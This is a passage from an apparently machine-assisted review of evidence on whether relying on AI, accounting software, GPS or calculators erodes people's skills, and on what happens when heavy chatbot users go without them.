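The letter in Endoscopy interprets the Japanese data less favorably. Doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. This is hard to believe for the cancers, since doctors with AI would have had to miss about half of them. A more likely explanation is that more patients with cancer ended up in the rooms without AI, even though the researchers had matched the two groups. Either way, the study's detection rate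 does not show whether patients were better off.

Losing the software may also make no difference to performance. At Stanford, doctors tried a polyp detector for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it.

### Radiology and other specialties

In radiology, the strongest evidence is about work done with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. AI support increased the number of cancers detected and cut the reading work by 44%. None of the trial's three published analyses covered how well those radiologists read without AI afterwards. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) mentions a smaller study in which trainee radiologists made fewer errors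 after reading X-rays with AI. Laurah Turner, a dean at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that this study and the Polish one are not really comparable, because their doctors, designs and specialties all differ.

There is less evidence about other uses of medical imaging. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, treats the extent of deskilling as an open question. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans.

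Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and selected nine main studies of AI-assisted diagnosis. Only one of them, the Polish study, covered unaided skill after AI use, and the Norwegian trial was not included. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Still, in a US survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

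### Doctors who never learn the skill

Trainees may not yet have a skill to lose. In medicine, the failure to learn a skill in the first place is usually called never-skilling. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, the physicians Berzin and Topol introduced the term together with deskilling and mis-skilling, which means learning something wrong from faulty AI output. In *Nature Medicine*, Ke and colleagues (2026) then developed the idea for medical education.

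Cottingham reports that Nan Liu, a member of that team, described three ways it can happen. Suppose a trainee in an emergency department gives every patient's symptoms to a chatbot before thinking about them. The trainee never practises narrowing down a list of possible illnesses, so the reasoning doesn't develop, which Liu's team calls competency acquisition failure. The trainee also can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one, because that takes independent knowledge of the illness. This is a calibration deficit. Someone who rarely reasons alone may also stop noticing when they are unsure, which the team calls metacognitive erosion. The third problem makes the first two harder to notice, since the trainee doesn't feel that anything is missing.

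A before-and-after test misses this kind of harm, so a medical school would need to compare its trainees with similar ones who work without AI, and those will become hard to find.

Never-skilling can affect experienced professionals as well as students. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced doctor may know very little about an unusual illness. A doctor who lets AI handle all such cases stays a beginner at them for an entire career.

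Liu proposes that students show they can reason on their own before they use AI in clinical work, then practise finding errors in its answers, and only later learn to work alongside it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting access until trainees have basic clinical competence. Turner's college instead uses AI exercises from the first year. Turner thinks AI causes deskilling when it replaces effort but may improve skills when it demands effort. This agrees with the experiments in which pupils got hints instead of solutions, but those pupils were learning maths, and Turner's evidence from medical students is so far anecdotal.

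Withholding AI can also harm patients. In Norway the less experienced doctors were the ones the software helped, so a rule that kept it from them would leave some polyps undetected, and nobody has yet measured how much it would benefit the doctors' training.

### The accountants' software

Accountants who manage fixed assets have to calculate depreciation, the yearly loss in value of things like machines and vehicles. Suppose a firm buys a machine for €100,000. In its own accounts it spreads the cost over ten years, at €10,000 a year, but the tax rules let it deduct €20,000 a year for five years. After three years the two totals differ by €30,000, and an accountant has to record that difference correctly on the tax forms. An energy company may own thousands of such items, bought at different times and under different rules.

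Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this work as notoriously complex in the country they studied. The logic of the forms varies from case to case, and the law gives little practical guidance, so people learn mainly by doing. Differences left uncorrected for years can add up to a large mismatch that is very hard to trace to its source.

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is based in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does the accounts of other companies and used software to handle fixed assets. The unit used it for more than a decade according to Scientific American, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper. In 2015 the firm dropped the program to make its computer systems simpler and more uniform, and moved the work to another system that automated less of it.

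The accountants then found that they couldn't do the work properly by hand. According to the 2018 paper, they didn't know some of the steps existed, because the software had carried them out unseen. They left out some allocations, and the omissions went unnoticed for a year or more.

This was worse than being slow or out of practice, because an accountant who has forgotten how to do a step can look it up or ask someone, but one who doesn't know the step exists has no reason to. The delay also made the damage look smaller at first, since a manager who measured the drop in performance one month after the switch would have seen the extra hours but not the missing entries.

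The researchers learned of this by accident in November 2016, while interviewing 13 people at the firm about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets now that the software was gone. One of them, called Sue in the paper, said she felt unsure how to do the task. The researchers returned for more interviews until 2020 and spoke to 16 people in all, including the makers of the software, but the account of the removal is based mainly on three employees.

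Three people's memories are not enough to measure how much skill the firm lost, and the new system would have required more manual work even from a fully skilled team. But the accountants had little to gain by admitting that they couldn't do part of their job, and the interviewers avoided the words "skill erosion" unless an interviewee raised the subject first. The accountants' team leader, John, then acknowledged that the team's skills had eroded.

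The accountants may never have acquired some of the knowledge they lacked. Seven years of use would imply that the software arrived in about 2008. If so, Sue had been at the firm for years by then, but John and another accountant, Amy, had joined at about that time. John and Amy may have handled fixed assets by hand in earlier jobs, or hardly at all. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" for both losing knowledge and failing to develop it.

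### How the loss stayed hidden

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a causal-loop diagram, which shows how effects can feed back into their own causes. Balancing loops bring a system back towards where it started, as a thermostat does, while reinforcing loops make a small change keep growing.

They start from a standard pattern called "shifting the burden", in which someone can deal with a problem in a quick way or a slow way. A tired person, for instance, can drink coffee or sleep properly. Either reduces the tiredness, so each forms a balancing loop. But coffee also takes away the pressure to fix the sleep, and the longer the person relies on it, the harder it becomes to sleep properly. That side effect is a reinforcing loop, because poorer sleep leads to more coffee.

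For the accountants, the problem was a large amount of difficult work, the software was the quick solution, and knowing how to do the work was the slow one. The reinforcing loop has four steps:

1. The accountants rely more on the software.
2. They and their managers become complacent, assuming that all is well without checking.
3. They pay less attention to the work, and their skills weaken.
4. With weaker skills, they need the software more, which leads back to the first step.

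The third step involves three kinds of attention. Activity awareness is knowing what is being done to the figures and why. Competence maintenance is keeping one's own knowledge in use and up to date. Output assessment is judging whether the result is right. A person can stop doing one before the others. An accountant might still glance over the final totals long after losing track of how the program reached them.

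Managers also contribute to the loop. While the software works, an accountant who understands depreciation and one who doesn't can hand in the same correct report, so the firm's ordinary records don't measure *u* until the software is gone. A manager who judges people by their reports therefore has no reason to pay for training or to ask anyone to do a few cases by hand.

The model makes sense of the case and suggests where a firm could intervene. Having staff work through some cases themselves would weaken the loop at the third step, as sessions without AI are meant to do for doctors. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built the model after the event, from one firm, and it has no equations or rates, so it can't predict how many years of reliance it takes to lose a skill or whether a few manual cases a month would be enough to keep it. They showed it to professional accountants to see whether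 it was useful in practice. That gives some reassurance that the model is realistic, but it doesn't test whether complacency caused the loss. Lack of practice could have produced the same result, even in accountants who checked every report.

### How the accountants recovered

The firm made its accountants relearn the task by doing it, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe as laborious. According to the 2018 paper, the accountants reverse-engineered the old software, working out the steps it must have followed from what it had done. They also read manuals, took courses and brought in outside consultants.

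Reverse-engineering is an unusual way to recover a skill, and it was possible only because the old program followed fixed rules. For example, accountants could check, year by year, how the program had treated a machine bought in 2010 against the rules it should have followed. Doing the same with a chatbot's past answers would be harder, because a chatbot doesn't apply one set of rules to every case.

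The consultants helped in a different way, because they still knew the steps that the accountants didn't know were missing. Some companies had kept managing their fixed assets by hand, so other people in the profession still had this knowledge. If every other firm had adopted the same kind of software, a firm that lost its own would find fewer such people to hire.

Learning by doing was slow partly because mistakes took so long to show. Someone who forgets a step in a computer program often gets an error message within seconds, but the accountants could leave out an allocation and not find out until the following year.

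## What do heavy users report during days without an assistant?

The accountants learned what they could no longer do only after their firm had permanently dropped the software. Other researchers have asked heavy chatbot users to stop for a few days or weeks and describe what happens. Users say that work gets slower and more frustrating, that they accept lower standards and put some tasks off, and that the work they finish feels more like their own. In the largest experiment, though, two weeks without AI had no measurable effect on mood. None of these studies shows clinical withdrawal.

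### Four working days without a chatbot

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the university KAIST studied ten heavy users in South Korea. They had recruited eleven but excluded one who didn't follow the rules. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. All but one were between 22 and 26, and eight used a chatbot more than ten times a day.

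Participants tried to do without chatbots for four consecutive working days, and anyone who found this too hard could install a browser extension that blocked the chatbots. Whenever they wanted to use one, they recorded in an online diary the prompt they would have typed, how they felt, their stress on a scale of 1 to 5, and how they would do the task instead. They also wrote a reflection every evening. After the four days, the researchers interviewed each of them for about an hour.

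The participants made 200 diary entries. The researchers had asked for at least five per person per day, which comes to exactly 200, so the total doesn't show how often people missed their chatbot.

Web searching was one of the first difficulties. Participants had once found it straightforward, but choosing and rewording keywords now felt like too much work. One student had to think about how to get an answer with the fewest searches, whereas ChatGPT would have given it at once. The DJ stopped looking up some equipment because it took too long.

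People also misjudged how long their work would take. The English teacher became nervous when she saw how slowly she was finding teaching materials, and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Others lowered their standards. A computer science student who normally has ChatGPT correct her English messages to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect.

Participants could ask other people instead, but they expected to be a burden. One feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot.

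Some tasks didn't get done. The computer science student postponed work until the study was over, and another student gave up organising information that she would usually have given to a chatbot. An employer who looked only at the tasks people finished in those four days would underestimate how much performance dropped when the tools were removed.

Participants also described gains. They understood their work better because they had to build the reasoning themselves, whereas they had often accepted a chatbot's answer without following each step. Several had felt that work done with a chatbot was not really theirs, and took more pride in what they did alone. With time for fewer tasks, they had to choose which ones to do, and some realised they had been delegating the work that defined their profession. The computer science student, by contrast, saw herself as a researcher and decided that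 learning to code was not worth her time.

These gains are less certain than the difficulties. The evening questionnaire asked participants to describe any positive changes, which probably prompted some of these reports, and nobody checked whether participants understood their work better or did it better.

### Reorganised work or lost ability?

Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps appear because people have rebuilt their working habits around a chatbot that is always available, not because of individual failings or a loss of skill. Similarly, a person without a car can struggle to get around a town where the shops are far apart, even if they can walk as well as ever.

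This explains the slower pace and the reluctance to ask colleagues quite well. It also fits what participants said about the people around them. One student's professor had told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with, and anyone in that laboratory who stops using one falls behind, whatever their ability.

All ten participants thought that using chatbots had impeded their skills. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. A biology student who had never done a coding task without ChatGPT doubted that she could, and had little wish to learn.

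The biology student is describing missed learning, since she never had the skill. The developer may be describing the same thing, because he is early in his career and the study doesn't show whether he could ever find bugs unaided. Participants are more likely to have lost some skill at searching the web, which they had done for years. But searching can also feel hard just because ChatGPT is easier.

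Nobody tested the participants' skills, so no measurement supports either interpretation. Self-reports are a poor substitute, as the disc game and the accountants' case showed. The researchers also selected people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, which includes a statement about feeling less confident making decisions without the model. It is therefore not surprising that these participants described themselves as dependent.

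The study may still have missed the people who would be most affected by going without AI. The biology student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Similarly, some of METR's developers avoided tasks they would have had to do without AI.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a far larger experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

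The two groups did not differ significantly in daily working time, mood or general well-being. However, working time does not measure output, so people may have got less done in the same hours.

The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. Some of them asked relatives and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. One of the Korean participants had predicted that people would talk to each other more in a longer study. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the people who had stopped for longer were still less lonely. They also felt more competent (by 0.18 standard deviations), although nobody tested whether they were.

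Participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out people who would have found it hardest. Among those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had avoided AI throughout.

### When three assistants failed at once

People in these studies chose to stop using their assistants and knew when they would get them back, but on September 3, 2026, users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok lost theirs without warning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error at OpenAI kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and more errors followed. Anthropic's problems affected several Claude models and ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis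 that also affected its "compute partners", but nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause.

Outages are common, but Walker (2026) points out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that all three services rarely fail together. Someone who loses one assistant can usually switch to another, as the developers who lost Claude Fable 5 did. One of the Korean participants routinely moved between ChatGPT and Grok for a second opinion. On September 3, many people would have found their second choice down too, in the middle of the working morning in the eastern United States.

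There is little evidence of how these outages affected heavy users' work. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States and 2,800 from India. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users* (Miller, 2026) quotes a social media user who saw panic and thought people had stopped using their own brains. The complaints show that many people noticed, but a complaint takes seconds to file, and someone who lost a morning's work counts the same as someone who was merely curious. None of these reports measures lost work. Existing measurements, such as Wu's counts of new trading programs, cover much narrower groups.

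According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla, which analyses internet performance, examined 471 days of US reports to Downdetector, a website where people report faults. It counted a disruption day whenever one service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

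Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 very bad days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude's total is probably due in part to its growth. Very few people reported faults with it in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. As more people used it, an ordinary fault could more easily produce ten times the median number of reports. Someone who relied only on ChatGPT would have had two very bad days in three months.

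### Is it withdrawal in the clinical sense?

In medicine, withdrawal means symptoms such as craving, anxiety or irritability that begin when a person stops taking a substance and fade if they stay off it. Most substance withdrawal begins and peaks within seven days, according to *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms*. That trial is a good model for studying what happens when people stop using chatbots. Researchers randomly assigned regular pornography users to abstain for a week or carry on as usual, and asked both groups about craving and other symptoms every night.

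Zhao and colleagues came closest to this design, but they did not include craving among their outcomes. Their main result for mood is an average over the two weeks, which could hide a few bad days followed by recovery. The comparison group also gave up AI for a day, so distress on the first day would have affected both groups. Participants in the diary study rated their stress in every entry, which could have shown whether it faded, but Oh and colleagues do not report the ratings.

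One small study measured stress directly. In *Conceptualizing “Noaiphobia”*, Trabelsi, Bouchiba and colleagues (2026) asked 18 Tunisian students who used AI daily to write ten lines on a familiar topic in five minutes without AI, then to repeat the task with their usual chatbot after a ten-minute rest. Their heart rates averaged 93 beats per minute without AI and 77 with it, and they rated the task's stress at 73 out of 100 without AI and 28 with it. Trabelsi and colleagues accept that their design can't isolate withdrawal, because the difference could also arise from writing alone being harder or from the students having already thought about what to write by the second attempt. They also tested nobody who doesn't use AI, and such people might find the unaided task just as stressful.

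Much of the discussion of dependence comes from questionnaires. The Korean study selected its participants with the LLM-D12, which Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) developed with 526 users in the United Kingdom. People rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six concern instrumental dependency, or relying on the model for tasks and decisions, and six concern relationship dependency, or treating it as a companion. Yankouskaya and colleagues deliberately avoided a clinical framework because heavy reliance can be useful and need not be a disorder.

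The LLM Dependence Scale has 18 statements and is based on theories of addiction. According to Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, it covers functional dependence, meaning reliance on the model to get things done, and existential dependence, a deeper emotional attachment. Like some other scales of problematic chatbot use, it includes discomfort when the model is unavailable.

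But these scales record what people say about themselves on one occasion, usually while they still have the tool. They don't show whether discomfort appears after removal or whether it fades. Someone who agrees with "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" may be craving the model, or may have noticed correctly that it gives good advice. British users generally did not report much unease. On average, they rated a trial statement about feeling uneasy when making decisions without the model 2.77, on the disagreeing side of the scale.

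In the 2025 trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and answered questions about emotional dependence and problematic use. Tom's Hardware drew on research by OpenAI and MIT that included this trial for an article headlined *Some ChatGPT users are addicted and will suffer withdrawal symptoms*, but the trial did not test what happens to heavy users who lose a chatbot.

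Some people describe their own use as an addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined Reddit posts in which, according to Neuroscience News, users described anxiety when offline and even chest pain. These posts show that some users suffer, but people who post about addiction are not typical users. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept, and doctors have no official diagnosis for it.

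A study at the University of Calgary could help settle whether people go through withdrawal when they lose access to chatbots. Over about two weeks, participants have normal access, then a block they can bypass, then a full block, and then normal access again. They answer questions three times a day and visit the laboratory for cognitive tests and recordings of brain and heart activity. If stress rises during the full block and falls before access returns, that would be the first sign of a withdrawal pattern. The researchers have finished recruiting but have not published results.

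The strongest reactions to removal have come from people who lost a companion. When the chatbot app Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, users responded with grief and anger. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal. Some ChatGPT users mourned similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, distinguish this grief from dependency and from addiction-like use, and compare it to what patients feel when a therapist ends treatment abruptly. Users can feel it even if the service keeps running, because an update may change the personality they were attached to. Grief over a lost relationship does not show whether they can still write a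 report or find a bug.

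## Does satellite navigation weaken spatial memory?

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have relied on one for decades, but many drivers have followed satellite navigation (GPS) for well over ten years. People who follow GPS directions often learn less about the route than people who find the way themselves. It is much less certain that years of use weaken the general ability to navigate. The best-known evidence that it does is a set of weak correlations among 50 drivers, only 13 of whom took the tests again.

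### Mental maps and learned turns

People without GPS can use a mental map of where landmarks lie in relation to one another, or they can learn a series of turns, such as left at the bakery and right at the church. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) explain in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* that these methods depend on separate parts of the brain, and damage to one leaves the other working. Mental maps need the hippocampus, which also supports memory of events, while learned turns need the caudate nucleus, which also handles habits such as riding a bicycle.

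A memorized series of turns is enough for a daily commute, and people can follow it almost without thinking. But if a road closes, drivers need a mental map to work out a detour.

Turn-by-turn directions replace both methods. The device tracks the driver's position and chooses the route, so the driver doesn't need a mental map, and it announces each turn, so the driver doesn't have to remember any. Dahmani and Bohbot liken following GPS to navigating by learned turns, because in both cases a cue prompts a turn. But a commuter has had to learn to turn left at the bakery, whereas a GPS user can hear "turn left" on every trip without learning where to turn.

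The hippocampus seems to do less when someone else chooses the turns. In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) taught 24 people the layout of Soho in central London, then scanned their brains the next day while they watched films of walks through it. On half the walks, participants had to decide which way to turn to reach a destination, and on the other half they followed on-screen instructions about which button to press. When people were navigating, activity at the back of the right hippocampus rose and fell with changes in the number of streets connected to the one they had just entered. The researchers found no such relation when people were following instructions.

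That experiment measured brain activity during a few minutes of following instructions, and it does not show lasting harm. The participants also already knew the streets, unlike most people who need GPS in a strange town.

### Learning a route with GPS

In a 2008 experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups of people walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and the third had no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. At the end of a route, people judged the direction of the starting point and drew the route they had taken. According to Dahmani and Bohbot, the GPS users were less accurate at both tasks than the people with no aid.

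GPS did not help them even while they had it. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies, including this one, and report that the GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than both other groups. According to the British Psychological Society, the study's researchers suggested this was because the technology was unfamiliar, the small screen could not always show a person's position and destination together, and people stared at it instead of looking around. The unfamiliarity, at least, will have faded since 2008. The people with no aid also had an advantage because they had walked each route before.

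In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people following GPS-style directions made fewer errors on the way than people with a map or a compass, but they learned less about the layout of the area.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Miola and colleagues found six that compared how well GPS users and other people knew a place. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. The two favourable results are weaker than they look. In one, people could still use GPS during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more paths on a map than people who had asked for directions, but they remembered landmarks no better.

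Miola and colleagues combined experiments like these with surveys of everyday GPS use and found a correlation of −0.18 between GPS use and knowledge of an environment, with a plausible range of −0.28 to −0.08. This means GPS use accounts for about 3% of the differences in that knowledge between people. They rated more than two-thirds of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

Some of the gap may exist because the comparison group had more time to study a map beforehand. Dahmani and Bohbot count an experiment by Burnett and Lee among those in which guided people learned less. According to the review *Smartphones and Cognition*, half the drivers in that experiment studied a map of a simulated neighbourhood for as long as they liked and then drove unaided, while the other half had 20 seconds with the map and then received spoken directions.

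Directions seem to do less harm when people stay involved. People in a virtual building learned its layout better when they had to ask for their position and answer occasional questions about where things were than when a display always showed their position. This fits the GPT Tutor results.

None of these experiments measured a loss of skill. Someone who has driven to the dentist five times with GPS and can't get there without it hasn't learned that route, but may be able to learn new routes as well as ever. The drop in performance when GPS is taken away can still be dangerous. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit in northern Canada, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the stars. A GPS device may suggest the most direct route without accounting for safety, and a traveller who relies on it too heavily may die if it breaks down.

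### Does the general ability weaken?

To test the general ability, researchers have to compare how people who have used GPS to different degrees find their way in an unfamiliar place without it. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came closest to doing this as an experiment in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. They gave 17 people smart glasses that displayed GPS directions and asked them to use the directions for at least three hours a week for three months. Another 16 people walked without GPS over the same period, and the researchers encouraged them to find their way in new places.

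Before and after the three months, everyone explored a virtual town with a map on the screen, then navigated it without the map. The change in unaided performance did not differ measurably between the GPS users and the other group, either in how directly they reached their destinations or in how accurately they judged directions.

But this was a weak test. The glasses often malfunctioned, and people wore them with the GPS running for an average of only about 15 hours of walking or cycling. With 33 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation. The researchers also put the people who were readiest to wear the glasses in the GPS group, instead of assigning people at random. Brain scans suggested that connections between the hippocampus and some other regions weakened slightly in the GPS group and strengthened in the other. But none of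 the changes held up once Fajnerová and colleagues allowed for having tested 122 connections.

Dahmani and Bohbot studied GPS use over a much longer period but did not control who used it. They recruited 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and estimated from interviews how many hours each had spent using GPS. The drivers then explored two computer mazes whose paths spread out from a centre, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

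In the 12-path maze, drivers saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one led to an object. A driver might remember, as part of a mental map, that the object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids, or might just learn to turn left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently without moving the objects, so that turning left could now lead to the wrong path. Drivers had two tries at this, each scored out of four. In the 8-path maze, they also drew a map and described how they had found the objects.

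About three years later, the researchers invited all 50 drivers back, and 13 came. The table shows how GPS use correlated with performance. In every row but the last, a negative number means that heavier GPS users did worse or, among the 13 who returned, that their scores changed for the worse relative to lighter users'. Correlations in brackets could easily be due to chance by the researchers' standard.

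| Measure | 50 drivers: lifetime GPS hours | 13 drivers: GPS hours since the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Re-paired paths, first try | −0.22 | (0.05) |
| Re-paired paths, second try | (−0.08) | −0.68 |
| Map drawing | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Use of a mental map in the 8-path maze | −0.20 | (−0.27) |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 | (−0.57) |
| Attempts needed to learn the 12-path maze | (−0.06) | (0.12) |

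The correlations among the 50 drivers are small. The researchers had predicted that GPS users would do worse, so they tested only for that direction, which is a more lenient standard. On the usual two-sided test, a correlation in a sample of 50 must be about 0.28 to be significant, and none of these reached that. But nearly all of them point the same way, which is some evidence of a real, weak relation.

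Heavier GPS users also learned both mazes about as quickly as lighter users. They seem to have relied more on turns and less on landmarks, which is a disadvantage mainly when something changes. A driver who navigates this way might manage familiar journeys well and struggle only at a diversion.

The results from the 13 drivers who returned look stronger but are much less reliable. On the re-paired paths, GPS use was related to scores on only the first try among the 50 and only the second try among the 13. A real decline in mental mapping should have shown up on the first try as well. With scores out of four and so few people, an extra mistake or two could change the correlation considerably, and the plausible range for −0.68 is −0.91 to −0.10. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned the second test, and they warn that the correlations could be spurious. All 13 had also kept using GPS, so the study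 can't show how people's skills would have changed without it.

### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out the possibility that weak navigators turn to GPS to compensate. If they did, heavier users should have rated their own sense of direction lower, but lifetime GPS hours were almost unrelated to these ratings (correlation of 0.07). The researchers concluded that GPS use probably caused the poorer spatial memory.

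This check works only if people know how well they navigate, and these drivers apparently did not. In the 8-path maze, their ratings of their own navigation were unrelated to their performance. In the 12-path maze, those who rated themselves higher learned faster but made more mistakes when the paths changed. Someone who navigates badly without realising it may still get lost often and so start using GPS.

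Other studies do find that people who use GPS more rate their own sense of direction lower. Miola and colleagues put the average correlation at −0.25. They think the influence probably runs both ways, with poorer navigators using GPS more and so getting less practice. Personality and other abilities may matter too. According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend more on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way, less inclined to explore, and worse at mentally rotating objects. GPS might have weakened their mental rotation, but it seems at least as likely that people who find rotation hard also find maps hard and so rely on GPS.

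### What London taxi drivers can show

Unlike people who rely on GPS, trainee taxi drivers in London have to memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest to get a licence, which usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, tested and scanned 79 male trainees before they had learned the streets and retested most of them three to four years later, along with 31 men who were not training.

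At the start, the researchers found no differences in memory or brain structure between the men who would later qualify, those who would fail and those who were not training. By the end, the 39 qualified drivers who returned had gained grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, at the back of the hippocampus. The 20 unsuccessful trainees who returned and the comparison group showed no such change.

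Practice is the most likely cause of the growth, since the men who qualified had trained for about 35 hours a week and the others for about 17. But nobody assigned them to those hours, and Woollett and Maguire acknowledge that the successful trainees may have had a genetic advantage in how readily their brains adapt. The unsuccessful trainees had also become better than the comparison group at judging how close London landmarks were to one another, so people can improve at this without growth that a scan detects.

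*London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006) compared taxi drivers with bus drivers who had similar driving experience and stress but followed fixed routes. The taxi drivers had more grey matter towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front, so driving alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Like someone following GPS, a bus driver on a fixed route doesn't have to choose the way. But this was a single comparison of two groups, and it doesn't show that following fixed routes shrinks any part of the brain.

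It is also unclear whether the taxi drivers became better navigators in general or just learned London. Woollett and Maguire's qualified drivers were worse than the comparison group at recalling a complicated drawing after half an hour. According to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, taxi drivers also took longer than other people to learn where 16 objects lay on a table. If the extra tissue mainly stores knowledge of London's streets, GPS users may store fewer places without becoming worse at learning new ones.

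In *Talent in the taxi*, Woollett, Spiers and Maguire (2009) looked at what happens when taxi drivers retire and stop using their knowledge. Both the brain differences and the unusual pattern of memory scores appeared closer to normal in retired drivers. The researchers take this as a hint that the changes reverse with disuse. However, the study compared different people rather than following the same drivers into retirement, so the retired drivers may have differed in other ways.

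Even if the changes reverse, ordinary GPS users have much less to lose, because few of them ever memorised a city. Brain scans are also a poor guide to their ability to navigate. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* describes two studies of healthy people, one with 90 participants, that found no association between hippocampus size and success at navigating.

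### Has anyone taken GPS away?

None of the 23 studies in Miola and colleagues' review, which covered work found up to December 2022, took GPS away from habitual users and retested them after a period without it, so there is no direct evidence on recovery. The closest evidence comes from the smart-glasses experiment, in which the 16 people who walked without GPS for three months did not improve measurably more than the GPS users. However, the researchers did not record how much these people walked in unfamiliar places, and some may never have relied on GPS.

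## Did calculators weaken arithmetic?

Calculators seem to have done little harm to most schoolchildren's arithmetic. Researchers have compared classes with and without them since about 1969, which makes them the best-studied case of people learning with a tool and then taking a test without it. On average, pupils taught with calculators do about as well on these tests as pupils taught without them. Children who don't yet know their multiplication tables are the most likely exception. Most of the comparisons lasted a school year or less, so they can't show what decades of use do to adults.

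### Tests with and without a calculator

Ray Hembree produced the first large summary of this research as a doctoral student, using calculators as an example to show how education researchers could do meta-analysis, a method of combining many studies statistically. His *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) drew 529 results from 79 reports covering kindergarten to the end of high school. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the findings in a journal in 1986. Ellington published a meta-analysis of 54 studies in 2003. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compared the two meta-analyses for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that assesses teaching methods.

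The table gives the average advantage, in standard deviations, of pupils taught with calculators over pupils taught without them.

| | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 | Ellington, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, no calculator in the test | +0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Computation, calculator allowed in the test | +0.64 (29 studies) | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (33 studies) | +0.22 (12 studies) |
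| Attitude to maths | +0.19 (56 studies) | +0.20 (12 studies) |

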